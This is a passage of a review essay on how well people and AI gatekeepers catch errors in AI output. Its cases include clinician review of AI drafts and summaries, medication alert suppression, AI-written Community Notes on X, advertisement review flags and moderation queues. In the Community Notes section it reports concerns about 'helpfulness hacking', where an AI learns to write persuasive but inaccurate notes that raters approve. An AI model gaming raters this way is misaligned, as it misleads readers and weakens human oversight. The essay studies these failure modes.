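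A rough calculation from the Google DeepMind figures suggests that, if errors were independent, the formula would give an accuracy of about 89%, the same as routing with unaided people. It would need an average of about 1.3 human ratings per sentence across all sentences, while routing used about 0.8. The extra ratings would provide a check on the AI's confident errors, which people never see under routing.

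People and AI often find the same cases hard. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, an earlier paper on the method, that the method remains less accurate than the AI alone if the AI is better than people and their errors overlap heavily. Both papers recombined decisions that people had made separately. In a workplace, the second person would probably know the case was disputed and might judge it differently as a result.

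### Human ratings for training and evaluating models

AI developers train models by rewarding outputs that raters prefer, and they use ratings to measure how good the models are. AIs now do some of the rating, but Jain and colleagues note that developers still use human ratings to train and test the AI raters. If people see an AI's verdict before they rate an output, they can repeat its mistakes, which then enter the data as human judgments.

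This could make an AI rater look better than it is. Suppose a developer tested Google DeepMind's fact-checker on the 280 low-confidence sentences by comparing its verdicts with one person's rating of each. An unaided person would agree with it about 58% of the time, close to its true accuracy of 60.5%. A person who had seen its reasoning and verdict would agree about 74% of the time. The fact-checker would seem 16 points better, although nothing about it had changed. (The calculation treats each wrong human rating of a sentence that the AI got wrong as agreement with the AI.)

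In training, the same effect would reward a model for errors that the AI rater misses. Shi and colleagues warn that feedback can keep rewarding wrong or unsafe behaviour even after human review.

If routing lets the AI label every training example it is confident about, its confident errors go into the data. In the Google DeepMind study, nearly 8% of the AI's labels would have been such errors. More human ratings of low-confidence cases would not correct them. Human ratings meant to check an AI should therefore include some cases where it is confident, and they should come from people who haven't seen its verdict.

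More capable AI will make this kind of check harder. The Google DeepMind study used trained fact-checkers' answers as the correct ones, so it could measure the AI's errors only because the fact-checkers were more reliable than the AI. Once an AI is as good as the experts, a disagreement between them no longer shows which one is wrong. Jain and colleagues expect researchers to then need new ways to establish the right answer, except on questions about what people want, where human preferences determine the correct answer. On those questions, high AI confidence is a weak reason to stop asking people.

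## Does screening help clinicians who review AI drafts and alerts?

AI gatekeepers can find errors in medical text that clinicians miss, but studies have not shown that clinicians then send or sign more accurate documents. The best evidence of a benefit in practice comes from an older kind of automated advice, the alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug.

### Replies to patients without a gatekeeper

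Many patients write to their doctors through a secure website called a patient portal, and some health systems use a language model to draft replies. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested whether doctors catch errors in these drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 simulated messages, each with an AI draft they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

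On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. For each flawed draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error, so none of the four was easy to catch. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

These physicians caught only about one third of the flawed drafts, so a gatekeeper could help a lot. By the rule given earlier, a gatekeeper that stopped at least a third of the flawed drafts could not increase the number of flawed drafts they sent. If the gatekeeper only flagged errors, and the physicians stopped looking for any others, its flags would have to lead them to repair more than a third of all the flawed drafts for them to send fewer than before.

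In real clinics, fewer flawed drafts may reach patients because clinicians don't use most AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* similarly reports, from more than 146,000 primary care conversations, that the drafts could add editing work. A gatekeeper might therefore also save time by withholding drafts when editing them would take longer than writing a new reply.

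### Comparing a draft with past replies

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built an automated checker for drafts at Stanford Health Care, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. A general-purpose model lacks information about how a particular clinic handles, say, a request for a repeat prescription, so the checker looks up how the clinic's staff answered similar messages.

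The archive holds about 147,000 exchanges from late 2024 and early 2025. Software turns each message into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. When a new message arrives, the system filters the archive by physician, department and specialty, and ranks the remaining messages by similarity. It gives the checking model up to five of the closest messages, with the clinicians' replies. The model uses these as background to decide whether the AI's draft contains an error. If it finds one, it chooses from 59 error types in five broad domains. A physician who examined the results of 56 searches judged 86% of them helpful.

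A physician then labelled the errors in 100 drafts, and the researchers compared these labels with the checker's. In the table, precision is the share of the checker's labels that the physician also assigned.

| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, exact type of error | 29.4% | 57.8% |
| Precision, exact type of error | 22.7% | 44.0% |
| Catch rate, broad domain | 57.5% | 64.4% |
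| Precision, broad domain | 46.7% | 59.5% |

Past replies improved both measures, so the checker was not just raising more objections. But more than half of its specific objections differed from the physician's.

These figures count labels, and one draft can have several. The physician found at least one error in 57 of the drafts, while the checker flagged only 36 drafts even with past replies. The checker therefore flagged at most 63% of the flawed drafts and left at least 21 unflagged.

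The real figure is probably lower because the researchers sampled equal numbers of drafts in which the automated check had and had not found an error. The checker with past replies flagged 36% of the drafts in the sample, but only about 20% of the full set of 1,570. Unflagged drafts contain the errors that the checker missed, so including too few of them makes the catch rate look better. If the flagged and unflagged drafts in the sample were typical of those in the full set, correcting the proportions lowers the maximum from 63% to about 43%.

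The checker also tended to flag different kinds of faults than the physician did. The physician found clinical reasoning faults in 54 drafts and communication faults in 16, while the checker found them in 36 and 32, respectively. The checker often called straightforward instructions ambiguous and missed breaches of local procedures, including some procedures that staff know but have never written down.

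Chen and colleagues did not test whether clinicians decide better with the flags, but they did run the checker on drafts that clinicians had already used or discarded. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 used drafts and 0.69 in the 1,438 discarded ones. Failing to answer the patient's question and including another patient's data were both less common in the used drafts. Some subtler errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common. These differences were at most 1.1 percentage points and could be due to chance, since the used drafts contained only 36 errors in total.

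If the pattern is real, clinicians already reject many drafts with obvious faults. Flagging those drafts would mainly save reading time, and the checker would improve replies only by catching subtle errors.

### Flags on medical summaries

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed clinicians a gatekeeper's flags. CARE checks AI summaries of medical records and conversations. It flags summary statements that the source doesn't support, and source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. CARE assesses each source sentence separately, which avoids the open question "Is anything missing?" that AI gatekeepers answer badly.

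A model scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely the summary is to have omitted it. CARE flags the sentence if both scores reach their thresholds. The operator sets a limit on the average share of omissions that may go unflagged, such as 15%, and CARE uses labelled example documents to choose thresholds that meet this limit with 95% confidence. Of the threshold pairs that pass its statistical test, it picks the one that flags the fewest sentences. With a 15% limit, the test needs at least 19 examples, because even a perfect result on n examples gives a p-value of 0.85ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 19.

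For unsupported statements, the rule is simpler. Let k be the number of example documents, out of n, in which at least one unsupported statement has no flag. CARE chooses the threshold with the fewest flags for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 15%

With 100 examples, up to 14 may contain an unflagged error. The rule controls the risk for an average document, not for each one.

The two thresholds for omissions have to be set together. When the researchers set the importance threshold alone and then added the second condition without recalibrating, the average share of omissions left unflagged rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on the dataset. An operator who adds a second filter to a tested gatekeeper can likewise invalidate the original test result.

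Meeting the limit can still leave the clinician with most of the source to read. CARE flagged 26% to 29% of the source sentences for radiology reports and doctor–patient conversations, but 62% to 72% for long hospital records and research articles. Even then, 56% to 94% of the long documents had at least one omission that CARE did not flag. Whether CARE meets the limit also depends on who labels the examples, and GPT-5 labeled these. Two clinicians checked 15 of the conversations, and by one clinician's labels, CARE left 21% of the omissions unflagged, above the 15% limit.

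Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper tested the flags. Each reviewed 25 summaries, which were randomly assigned to appear with flags (37 reviews) or without (38). The clinicians highlighted important source sentences missing from each summary, then edited the summary.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
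| Unsupported statements that the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise to 79.0% is the study's main result, but this figure counts an omission as found whenever CARE flagged it, even if the clinician disregarded the flag. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Most importantly, summaries edited with flags were no more complete than those edited without them. In an automated check of 70 edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points either way.

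The flags don't explain the difference for unsupported statements either. Clinicians who had flags changed 51% of the flagged unsupported statements and 58% of the unflagged ones.

False alarms may partly explain the weak effect. Clinicians saw an average of 25 omission flags per summary, of which only 17.7% pointed to an omission in GPT-5's answer key. But the sentences clinicians highlighted themselves matched the key even less often (15.2%), so part of the problem may be disagreement about what belongs in a summary. One clinician also reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which left little use for flags.

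The clinicians showed no sign of searching less carefully for omissions that CARE had missed, though the comparison is rough. CARE flagged 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians highlighted about 67% of those. They also highlighted about 52% of the omissions CARE had missed, compared with 50.4% of omissions when they worked without any flags. With only three readers, a moderate drop could easily go undetected, and the readers may have been unusually careful because they were co-authors. The flags also came from an earlier version of CARE.

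### A guardrail for the patient and a note for the physician

Google's g-AMIE, a version of the research system AMIE, which interviews patients by text and proposes diagnoses, uses a gatekeeper for a different purpose. One agent conducts the interview while a second checks each message before the patient sees it (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). If a message contains individual medical advice (a diagnosis or plan for that patient), the second agent rewrites it, making up to three attempts. A third agent then writes a clinical note with possible diagnoses, a plan and a draft message to the patient. Later, a physician reads the note and the transcript, makes edits, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

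The second agent controls only whether the patient receives advice before a physician has approved it. It does not check whether the advice is right, and no separate gatekeeper checks the note for errors before the physician reads it. The study is therefore better evidence on how well physicians review detailed AI work than on the effect of screening that work first.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. Each scenario took place three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note. More experienced physicians reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians rated the results.

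| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged the final overall quality favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
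| Reviewing physician's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The remaining 10% of g-AMIE's consultations were unclear cases, and none definitely contained individual advice. Only one person rated each consultation, and raters often disagree about what counts as advice. Because the human groups had no second agent checking their messages, the comparison can't show how much that agent contributed.

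The results are weak evidence of how good the clinicians are in ordinary practice. They had no training in this way of working, and physicians normally discuss diagnoses with a patient as they go. In *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), Google itself warns that the study probably underestimates clinicians significantly.

The reviewing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13 (last row of the table), which is the most important result for staged review. Across all three groups, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read, but independent raters found no significant improvement after the edits. The raters also judged that 43% of g-AMIE's messages to patients had not received appropriate edits.

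This fits the earlier finding that people can make results worse when the AI is more accurate than they are, but there are other explanations. Good diagnoses have more room to get worse than to get better, and the reviewers and raters may have wanted different things from a note. Many edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes. The reviewers also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and ratings of the diagnoses may not reflect those corrections.

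Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The reviewers still found the work demanding, and g-AMIE's long notes took slightly longer to review than human-written ones. Combining an AI interview with physician review may save time, but the g-AMIE study doesn't show that the physician's review made the advice more accurate.

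### Alert fatigue

Hospitals have used medication alerts for much longer than AI drafts. When a clinician prescribes a drug, software checks it against the patient's record and warns of problems such as an excessive dose, an allergy or a dangerous interaction with another drug. The clinician can usually override the warning. Most of these systems use fixed rules, not AI, but they pose the same problem as a gatekeeper that flags too much.

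*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue: clinicians pay less attention to alerts because so many are unimportant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* adds that overriding can become a habit, so clinicians also overlook warnings that could prevent harm.

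A high override rate can also mean that clinicians are right to ignore most alerts. In intensive care, they override about 90% of interaction alerts, and 84% of those overrides seem appropriate, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. At these rates, clinicians would rightly override 76 of every 100 alerts, wrongly override 14, and follow 10. Even if all 10 deserved a response, they would have acted on only 10 of about 24 useful alerts, or about 41%.

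Clinicians override fewer alerts when the alerts are more specific to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The rate also differed by setting, at 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine.

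### What suppressing alerts gains and loses

Suppression means hiding alerts of little value so that clinicians notice the rest. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* summarises the strongest evidence for it, a cluster-randomised trial with 9,887 intensive care patients. The units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only of high-risk drug interactions. Patients then received about 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. Clinicians also properly monitored more of the remaining combinations, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

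Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial, so some of the benefit may have come from introducing alerts rather than hiding some of them. The trial's main outcome also covered only high-risk combinations, so it can't show whether hiding the other alerts caused harm. The shorter stays suggest that any harm was small.

Suppressing alerts can help even if some insignificant ones get through. *Using shared clinical decision support* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number by 75%, to about 12, and clinicians accepted the new alerts more readily. Even if the redesign had kept every significant alert, about two thirds of those 12 would have been insignificant.

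People chose the rules in that trial, but a model can also decide which alerts to show. Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, reviewed ten studies of AI methods. Five of the studies measured the number of alerts, which fell by 14% to 90%. Only two of the ten systems were in use in a hospital, and nobody had tested any of them on data from another hospital.

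Lee and colleagues (2022) combined a model with the existing rules for children's prescriptions at a Korean hospital. Liu and colleagues (2022) hid alerts that users would probably ignore. Corny and colleagues (2020) and Balestra and colleagues (2021) used models to select prescriptions for a pharmacist to check.

| Study | What the model achieved | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 158 alerts a month instead of 1,613 | 19% of prescribing errors |
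| Liu and colleagues | Hid up to 54% of alerts | At most 1% of the alerts that users would have acted on |
| Corny and colleagues | 74% of its warnings were correct, compared with 54% for the older system | 26% of prescriptions that needed a pharmacist, none of them life-threatening |
| Balestra and colleagues | Pharmacists could skip about 35% of orders (calculated from the reported scores) | 1% of orders that needed a pharmacist |

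The loss in Liu and colleagues' study looks small partly because they defined a useful alert by what users did, not by what users should have done. A model trained on this definition learns to hide an important warning if clinicians habitually ignore it, and the hidden warning doesn't count as a loss. In the intensive care example above, all 14 alerts that clinicians wrongly overrode would look safe to suppress.

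A more precise system can also produce fewer useful alerts in total. Segal and colleagues (2019) compared a hospital's existing alerts with those of MedAware, a commercial system that looks for unusual prescriptions. The existing system raised alerts on 37.1% of prescriptions, and 16% of those alerts were clinically relevant. MedAware raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions, and 85% of those were relevant. Per 1,000 prescriptions, the existing system therefore produced about 59 relevant alerts and MedAware about 3, and clinicians changed the treatment after about 20 of the existing system's alerts and 2 of MedAware's. The hospital ran MedAware in addition to the existing system, so it kept the other alerts. Judging by the percentages alone would greatly understate the risk of replacing the existing system with MedAware.

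Whether a suppression model helps depends on how much more attention clinicians pay to the remaining alerts. If they act on 41% of useful alerts and the model hides 19% of the useful ones, they must act on about 51% (0.41/0.81) of the useful alerts that remain to respond to as many as before. None of the ten studies measured the change in attention directly enough to settle the question, but the intensive care trial is more convincing because it counted the drugs that patients received.

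A hospital can make an alert less intrusive instead of hiding it, but clinicians may then ignore it almost completely. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three levels of alert. The system intercepted 97% of the problem prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those that triggered a warning, and 1% of those that triggered only a reminder. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so their prominence may not explain the whole difference. But drugs prescribed for an inappropriate condition got through more often because the hospital had downgraded those alerts to reminders. Reminders may be acceptable for low-risk problems, for which the study recommends them, but a hospital shouldn't assume that displaying a reminder provides protection.

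## What has content moderation shown about screening AI outputs?

Content moderation offers a much larger record of people's final decisions than the clinical studies do, because X publishes the ratings people give Community Notes. Volunteers propose and rate these notes, which correct misleading posts. Since September 2025, AI writers have also been able to propose notes, but people's ratings still determine which ones readers see.

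### From a user's request to a published note

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI-written notes are produced on X. The process starts when a reader who doubts a post requests a note or questions the post in a reply, for example by asking X's chatbot Grok whether it is true. X sorts these posts into four feeds for AI writers, which are programs that X or outside developers run. The largest feed receives about 24,000 posts a day and the smallest about 430, and a post moves to smaller feeds as more readers question it. An AI writer takes a post from a feed, searches for evidence, drafts a note and submits it to the raters, who can see that AI wrote it.

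A new writer must pass an entry test on its last 50 trial notes before raters see its work. The table combines Miller and colleagues' description of that test with the format rules in X's developer guide.

| Check before the raters | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Every note | A source link, at most 280 characters, and one note per post from each writer |
| Links | The 50 trial notes | Links work in at least 95% |
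| Abuse | The 50 trial notes | A classifier finds no harassment or abuse in at least 98% |
| ClaimOpinion | The 50 trial notes | At least 30% score above the weakest fifth of past helpful notes, and at most 30% score as low as the weakest twentieth |

ClaimOpinion is a model that uses past ratings to predict whether raters will find that a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. X's *Evaluate Community Notes* describes how developers can get this score for a single draft, but X does not tell them they must. None of the checks in the table tests whether a note is true or whether its source supports it. The entry test also excludes few writers, since 47 of the 52 accounts that completed 50 trial notes passed.

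After that, raters' past verdicts limit how much a writer can submit. X calculates a hit rate from the writer's recent notes:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit up to 500. If raters found eight of a writer's last ten decided notes unhelpful, its limit falls to two a day. The quota limits how much of the raters' time a bad writer can waste, though it can't stop a particular bad note.

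Raters mark each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't simply average these ratings, because one political camp could then push through the notes it likes. According to Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, the algorithm models the rating that user u gives note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The product f_u × f_n measures how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, and X shows the note if this score is high enough.

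Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes, and μ + i_u is 0.5 for everyone. Everyone on the left rates the first note 1, and everyone on the right rates it 0. Both groups give the second note an average of 0.8. Both notes average 0.8 overall, but the first has an i_n of 0 because viewpoint explains all its support, while the second has an i_n of 0.3. In practice, a note also needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

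Raters have to see a flawed note before they can reject it, so the note may still spread beyond them. Columbia Journalism Review reported in November 2025 that screenshots of an incorrect AI-written note spread even though raters never approved it.

### Filters that save raters' time

Most of the screening happens inside the AI writers, and each operator chooses its own filters. X runs the largest, the Community Writer. Its first model predicts which posts could earn a helpful note. Two language models then research the post and draft notes, and several other models reject weak drafts. One predicts how raters will respond, one compares the draft with recent successes and failures, and one checks screenshots of the sources against any picture or video in the post.

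The table follows posts from the largest feed through these filters over 28 days in June 2026.

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Judged worth trying | 116,649 |
| Received a draft | 76,787 |
| Had a note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
| Had a submitted note that raters found helpful | 946 |

Even after all this filtering, raters found a note helpful on only about one post in ten. Another model therefore tracks the ratings as they arrive and deletes notes that seem unlikely to be rated helpful, sometimes after only three ratings. The Community Writer produced 52% of helpful notes that month while using 22% of all ratings, or nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes, so they are assessing their own system, but X has released the writer's code.

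X does check accuracy automatically in a related feature, Collaborative Notes, where an AI drafts a note and raters suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) report in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that automated gates reject drafts that look like spam, have an unusual style or score low on a model's estimate of accuracy. The system may try again up to ten times after a rejection, which carries the risk described earlier for repeated reviews.

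De and colleagues analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. People's suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially those that challenged the draft's main claim. Even so, X showed these notes less often than notes by people or AI alone, and a shortage of ratings was a major obstacle. Automated checks can reduce the number of bad drafts but can't supply the ratings a good draft needs.

### Comparing AI and human notes fairly

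Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compares its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

In the researchers' note-writing system, Grok gathered evidence and GPT-5-mini decided whether each post needed a note. GPT-5-mini declined to write notes for 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find the posts misleading, and for another 6.9% because the evidence was insufficient. It wrote notes for the rest, and automated checks then filtered the notes by their links, length and ClaimOpinion score.

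| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Shown as helpful | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Judged not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average helpfulness score, all raters | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average helpfulness score, shared raters only | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The AI notes reached readers less often, but they also had less exposure. The AI could write a note only after enough users had questioned a post, and where a post had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The algorithm also pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings, so a late note's ratings must be more favourable to reach the same score.

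To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only the 13,721 ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored higher on average (last row of the table). With so few ratings per note, hardly any notes reached the threshold for display, and the difference in the share that did (2.4% vs. 1.9%) could be due to chance.

A separate analysis of all the ratings found that politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on the 0-to-1 scale, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The results therefore support the claim that AI notes can match human ones with a varied audience, and give weaker support to the claim that AI notes are better.

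The AI note writer's filters seem to have been weakest at recognising when a note wasn't needed. Raters called the AI note unnecessary in 36.6% of ratings that were less than fully favourable, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI had often taken a joke or an opinion literally. GPT-5-mini both decided whether a post needed correcting and wrote the correction, so a joke it misread could pass the filter and receive a note.

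### How much of Community Notes AI now writes

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the American think tank R Street Institute, covers every note from September 2025 to March 2026. In that period, 24 AI writers produced 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

This reverses the order that Li and Bakker found, probably because the two studies compare different things. AI writers choose from posts that readers have already questioned, while people can write about any post, including ones too obscure to attract ten ratings. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, X showed 18.0% of human notes, about twice the general rate. So much of the AI writers' advantage in the R Street figures may come from their choice of posts.

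Purnell also calculated that, among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. But the reported rates imply that about 80% of AI notes and 87% of human notes never received a verdict. Purnell suggests that steering raters towards notes by the most successful writers could nearly double the corrections that readers see. That would happen only if the undecided notes are about as good as the decided ones. Some are undecided because too few people rated them, but others had many ratings, and nearly all the favourable ones came from one political side.

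AI's share of proposed notes rose from 0.2% in September 2025 to 12.7% in March 2026, and by June X's own Community Writer alone proposed 41%. AI's share of the notes that readers see is higher. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May, and Miller and colleagues found that the Community Writer alone wrote 52% in June.

Indicator described the people behind the AI contributors as hobbyists and researchers. More recently, DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers, which fits Miller and colleagues' account. If the Community Writer has a systematic weakness that raters don't notice, about half of all published notes could share it.

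People still propose notes on many posts that AI misses. In June, 30% of posts with a helpful note had no proposal from AI, while 42% had none from people.

### Does "helpful" mean accurate?

A helpful rating measures whether people with different views want readers to see a note. Accuracy should influence that, and some evidence suggests it does. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But those notes predate X's AI writers, and there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines.

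The evidence on the accuracy of AI notes is indirect, because neither Li and Bakker nor Miller and colleagues had experts check the notes' facts. Raters can attach tags to explain their ratings, but a tag about accuracy is only the rater's opinion. In Li and Bakker's study, raters praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes (58.2% vs. 51.2% of favourable ratings) and complained less often of bias or an argumentative tone (15.4% vs. 22.3% of critical ratings). They called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% vs. 22.6%), so the AI notes' better reception seems to come from their sources and tone.

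The difference between helpful and accurate matters more when a writer learns from ratings. Li, De and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, warned in 2025 of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI learns to write persuasive notes that raters approve even when the notes are wrong. The Community Writer favors notes that raters are likely to approve at nearly every step. X trained one of its writing models on what people had found helpful. The system then picks the draft with the best ClaimOpinion score from up to three, and rejects drafts that another model predicts raters will dislike. The check of sources against pictures and videos is one of the few steps that directly test the evidence.

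Such filters could raise the flaw rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 100 drafts are inaccurate but unusually persuasive. If a filter passes 60% of those and 30% of the accurate ones, 6 inaccurate and 27 accurate drafts remain, and the flaw rate rises from 10% to 18%. If raters tend to notice errors, a filter that imitates them will lower the flaw rate instead. Ratings alone can't show which is happening, because they include the raters' own mistakes.

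### Flags on AI-generated advertisements

Ratings on X also can't show how a gatekeeper's flags change what people see in an output, because X's raters don't receive flags. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, using 15-second product advertisements that their company generates with AI. Such an advertisement can be unusable if it shows a garbled label or a pocket that the real trousers don't have.

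Several AI gatekeepers checked the advertisements' product, scene quality, pronunciation, script, sound and captions, and flagged problems. Five reviewers at the company then examined 120 advertisements with the flags visible. They had to accept or reject each flag and could add other problems. Later, two reviewers examined 60 of the same advertisements with the flags hidden. One had never seen the advertisements, and the other had reviewed them with flags two weeks earlier.

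| | Flags visible | Flags hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes marked as showing the product wrongly | 58% | 26% |
| The same, for the reviewer who did both | 57% | 19% |
| Median time per review | 4.1 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

Extra time doesn't seem to explain the difference. In reviews that took at least 4.1 minutes with flags hidden, reviewers still marked only 35% of scenes, while reviewers who saw flags marked 65% of scenes in the same advertisements. Flags may also have kept attention from fading. The reviewer who worked both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20 without flags, compared with 61% and 59% in the same two sets with flags.

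Additional marks help only if they are correct. The researchers tested the product gatekeeper on 120 other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing its results. It flagged 26 of the 29 defective scenes (90%), but also 30 of the 91 sound ones, so only 46% of its flags (26 of 56) were correct. Yet reviewers accepted 75% of its findings in the main study.

This gap looks like automation bias, but the gatekeeper may have been more precise in the main study than in the test. It flagged 70% of scenes in the main study and only 47% in the test, which suggests that the main study contained more defects. If its catch rate and false-rejection rate were the same in both, about 65% of the scenes in the main study were defective and about 84% of its flags were right. An acceptance rate of 75% would then be too low, if anything. The test may also understate the gatekeeper's precision because it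 treats the labels of unaided people, who may miss subtle defects, as correct.

The opposite explanation is also possible, because accepting a flag took one click and copied the finding into the reviewer's answer. Flags therefore made problems easier to mark as well as to notice. Agarwaal and colleagues have no independent labels for the main study and concede that they can't tell how many of the additional marks were correct.

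Reviewers accepted some kinds of flag much more often than others. They rejected 153 of the 187 pronunciation flags. They accepted findings of garbled product text in 90% of votes, but findings about shape, colour, logo or markings in only 61%. Garbled text and mispronounced words may be easier to check than a small change in a product's shape. If so, reviewers are most likely to follow a wrong flag when checking it takes careful comparison.

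The uncertainty matters because one scene with a wrong product is enough to reject an advertisement under the company's rules. By the majority's marks, that rule alone would reject 117 of the 120 advertisements, although a person can overrule it. The company loses good advertisements because of the flags if many of the marks are wrong, but if most are right, reviewers without flags would have let many misleading scenes through.

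### Posts that no reviewer ever sees

The advertisement reviewers saw every scene, but a large platform can't have people review every post. Usually a classifier estimates each post's risk, and the platform uses fixed thresholds to decide whether to remove it and whether to send it to a person. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Thodoris Lykouris and Wentao Weng (2024) modelled what happens when there are too few reviewers and the classifier learns from their decisions.

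In their model, the AI makes a provisional decision to keep or remove each new post and chooses whether to add it to the reviewers' queue. It also chooses which waiting post the reviewers examine next. A reviewer discovers how harmful the post really is and can reverse the AI's decision. The reviewer's finding then becomes training data for the AI. The system can lose in three ways:

- **Classification loss:** the AI misjudges a type of post because it has learned from too few or unrepresentative examples.
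- **Idiosyncratic loss:** the AI is right about a type of post on average but wrong about a particular post that nobody reviews.
- **Delay loss:** a post waits in the queue while the AI's wrong decision remains in force.

Fixed thresholds for sending posts to human review don't account for the length of the queue. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 posts an hour, and a breaking story raises the number above the threshold from 80 an hour to 300. After three hours, 600 posts are waiting, and a new one may wait six hours. Sending more posts to reviewers reduces the loss from leaving posts unreviewed (idiosyncratic loss) but increases delay. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm therefore weighs the expected benefit of reviewing a post against the congestion it would add.

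The queue also determines what the AI can learn. Reviewers' labels can correct its false alarms, but not its estimates for harmful posts that score too low to be reviewed. Suppose 1,000 posts use a new phrase to advertise a scam. The classifier puts their risk at 2%, but 400 of them are harmful. If only posts with a risk above 10% go to reviewers, nobody reviews any of the 1,000, so there are no labels to show that the 2% estimate is too low. Retraining on reviewed posts won't directly correct it, and neither will hiring more reviewers unless the threshold falls. If the classifier instead scored harmless posts at 40%, reviewers would see them and their labels would correct the mistake.

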